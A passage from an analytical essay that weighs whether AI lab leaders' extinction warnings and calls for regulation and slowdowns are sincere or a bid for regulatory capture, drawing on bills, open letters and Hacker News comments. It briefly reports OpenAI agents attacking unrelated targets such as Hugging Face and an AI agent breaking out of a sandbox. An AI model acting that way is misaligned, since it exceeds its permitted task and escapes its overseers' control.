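- **A chief executive** might sign with a probability of 60% if the danger were serious and 40% if it weren't, because signing brings publicity and influence either way. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.
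- **An academic** might sign with a probability of 30% if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. The odds rise to 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%.

An executive who cared only about profit might be equally willing to sign whether or not the danger was real. The ratio would then be 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. A critic who treats the signature as evidence against the danger would have to argue that executives sign more readily when there is nothing to fear, perhaps because it is safer to advertise a product as terrifying when it is harmless. That is possible, but it goes well beyond the claim that they had something to gain.

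The reader can't multiply by 3 again for each of the 255 academics, because the academics didn't reach their views independently. Many had read the same research, and some may have signed because Hinton and Bengio had. The list also leaves out everyone who declined an invitation to sign.

A signature may convey little even when it comes from an academic with no obvious commercial motive. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, is one of the 255 because CAIS listed him as a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School. On 1 June, days after signing, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar." He admitted that he should have focused on the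 word "extinction" and agreed with Lazar and colleagues that other AI risks were more urgent. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements, though his name was still on the list in October 2024.

Readings like Schneier's might raise the chance that an academic would sign when the danger wasn't serious. If that chance rose from 10% to 15%, the ratio in the example would fall from 3 to 2, and the reader would end at 33% instead of 43%. Nobody knows how many signatories read the sentence as he did.

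A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, thought the statement had to say little to attract such a broad range of signatories, since each further claim would have given someone a reason to refuse. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen* (2023), a professor of AI who had met many of the signatories called them some of the most reputable scientists in the field, but asked for a more specific account of their concerns. A statement that named a mechanism and a probability would probably have had fewer signatures, but readers would have learned more from each one.

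## What have the lab leaders done since, and what do Hacker News users say now?

The lab leaders' later conduct is one test of the suspicion that they wanted regulatory capture. A company with that aim should back rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and resist rules that mainly bind its own products. If its leaders meant the warning, it should accept burdens that its rivals escape. Much conduct fits both motives. Calling for regulation commits a company to little, and a slowdown that binds every lab would suit both an executive who fears AI and one who wants to keep a lead. A company's conduct is more informative when it accepts a burden alone or takes a position on a rule that spares small competitors.

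### California's bills and the Sacks charge

Three weeks after the CAIS statement, Time magazine published documents from 2022 in which OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk. This lobbying is consistent with Altman's complaints about the AI Act, but it concerned older models than the ones he said he feared.

A California bill, SB 1047, was a clearer test in 2024. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. An advocacy group affiliated with CAIS co-sponsored it. Hardly any startups spent that much on a model, so the burden would have fallen mainly on companies like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

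OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules instead. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

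The Hacker News commenters of 2023 had expected OpenAI to use doomsday warnings to get rules that would wipe out its small competitors. SB 1047 would have exempted nearly all of those competitors, and OpenAI opposed it. That opposition is consistent with the capture theory, which predicts that a company will resist rules aimed at itself. But Altman also gave up the licensing proposal that had started the suspicion. In May 2025, two years after recommending licences to one Senate committee, he told another that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." He probably wouldn't have said that if he still hoped to profit from licensing. OpenAI's record in this period looks more like that of an ordinary company that wanted few rules of any kind.

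Anthropic went further the next year and endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as compliant. Anthropic's support for a bill with that revenue threshold is evidence that it wasn't trying to crush startups. The endorsement is weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices, because it already published a safety framework and had little to change.

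But in October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt startups. A week later, Amodei pointed to the $500 million exemption and said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer about startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't cover a startup that wants to train a rival model and would have to comply once it grew past the threshold.

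The same month, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Hinton and Bengio were among the ten names at the top of its front page, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and it soon had more than 32,000 signatories. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Of the three appeals, they had signed only the one that made no demands of them.

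Amodei later explained his view of the pause letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He said the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but he published it long after the proposed pause, when rejecting it had no consequences. It also doesn't explain why he didn't sign the October 2025 statement, which would have let companies go on building and studying weaker systems.

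### A licensing system, of a kind

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government then also restricted OpenAI's release. An October analysis in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

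Something like the licensing that Hacker News users had feared had now arrived, and one of the supposed beneficiaries lost its best products for nearly three weeks. This is weak evidence about motive, since a company can attempt regulatory capture and fail. Amodei's actions afterwards are better evidence. In an essay that June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had asked for mandatory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism.

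In November, after the government had used such a power against Anthropic in June, Amodei (2026) proposed a broader one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. The proposal is better explained by sincere concern than by an attempt at regulatory capture. But it also included a well-defined administrative process, which would have given Anthropic some protection against a repeat of the June action.

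### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. A copy of the list from that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The executives at the top of the list include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but not Altman or Hassabis. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

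Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, signed and then answered critics who saw regulatory capture or hype behind it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he wrote that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and suspected that the objections came partly from fear that the danger was real. His testimony is some evidence of his colleagues' sincerity, but he had no better basis for guessing the critics' motives than they had for guessing his. The 267 people who signed anonymously are harder to accuse of seeking attention, though many presumably own shares in their employers, and anonymity also spared them any consequences for signing.

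In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators," outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, who check whether a company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Banks already have supervisors who work this way. Anthropic accepted the risk of embarrassment without waiting for its rivals, as we would expect if the warnings were sincere, though it also wanted governments to require evaluators at other companies.

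The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call on the day he published it, according to Parekh. But Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He also asked whether the industry should police itself at all, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere.

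Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Their argument follows the same logic as the Adam Smith remark a Hacker News user quoted in 2023. If companies agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on keeping up, and customers get worse products for their money. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Amodei's request is consistent with either fear of a race or an attempt to form a cartel, since both would require an agreement among competitors.

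A slowdown that a company makes alone is better evidence. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came at "a real competitive cost," as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, and it had commercial and legal reasons to do so whatever it thought about extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier."

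Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment.

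Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the six-week delay would achieve little by itself. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this estimate slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin the later training run with better methods. If the company reaches the same capabilities only a few days late, it gives up only a few days of its lead, though it may still lose sales by releasing a product later.

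Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. So Amodei was asking everyone to accept a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic had accepted alone. A worried executive would do that to avoid falling behind, and so would one who wanted credit for restraint while giving up little. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the measures to hurt the company.

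On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. One problem is that a lab could game it. A model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable.

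A fixed limit would bind the leading lab first and let the others catch up, which a company seeking capture should not want. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Until they do, nobody can calculate how much OpenAI would lose under the limit it has offered to accept. There is less evidence to judge Hassabis by. He backed Amodei's call in September, but support for a common slowdown fits either reading.

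### Hacker News in 2026

Hacker News users were still making the accusation in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* had 70 points about an hour after someone submitted it. The first commenter called it predictable that the company on top wanted the state to hold back its competitors. At least six other commenters made much the same charge. One thought the cost of audits modelled on aviation safety would prevent any new AI startups. Another read Amodei's demand that companies protect their weights as a ban on open-weight models, since a developer can't both guard its weights and publish them.

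Users flagged the first comment even though it had a positive score. Gackle, who was still moderating, turned the flags off and guessed that users had found the comment snarky.

Some replies were better than the accusation. One commenter thought it normal and healthy for companies to propose rules for their own industry, and rejected the idea that lawmaking is so fragile that a company's proposal will corrupt it unless the proposal covers everything. Another granted that the head of a company about to sell shares had reason to exaggerate, but found it "awfully binary" to disregard everything he said. Someone answered that the incentive was so strong that readers should treat his every word as marketing. A fourth commenter agreed that AI was a threat, and asked whether Amodei would support taxes and restrictions on building data centres. This is a better test of his sincerity than most on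 the site, because those measures would cost Anthropic money.

The person who had objected to the binary view also came under suspicion, for having posted only twice in five years. They replied that they were shy and felt outside the consensus on Hacker News. If others feel the same, the threads overstate how widely users share the suspicion of lab leaders. The same people also comment repeatedly. In a four-comment thread about an OpenAI policy document, SilverElfin called it "a blueprint for regulatory capture", having already made the charge at length under Amodei's essay. When another user resubmitted Howard's 2023 case against licensing that month, it got one point and no comments. There are too few threads to tell whether the accusation has become more or less common since 2023.

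Two of the arguments would have been hard to make in 2023. One was about Anthropic's coming share sale, which commenters saw as a new motive for its warnings. Several thought the company was timing them to suit the sale. The other was about China. In 2023 the free competitors that supposedly frightened OpenAI were mostly hobbyists working with Meta's leaked weights, but now they were Chinese companies whose open-weight models some users had already adopted. In one 2026 thread, an open-source developer complained that the leading American models refused to help with security problems, leaving Chinese models as the alternative. Another user argued that banning Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or foreign governments, and would only protect American companies from falling prices. Someone else replied that an American company could fear both an authoritarian state with powerful AI and the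 loss of its market.

SilverElfin had made trust in Amodei conditional on a written promise that Anthropic would not support any restrictions on open-source, open-weight or Chinese models. Anthropic partly answered this in July. It was not among the signatories of an open letter supporting open-weight models, as the programmer Willison noticed, and three days later it wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban" on them, without promising anything about the future. Anthropic also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another's. This would burden rivals and hardly affect Anthropic, so it fits the capture theory better than anything else the company has asked for, although any company might object to being copied.

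One commenter predicted that Anthropic would adjust its message because officials were listening, and because it had learned that involving the government didn't guarantee it a dominant position protected from competitors. In November, Amodei asked for officials to have more power over his company than he had asked for in June.
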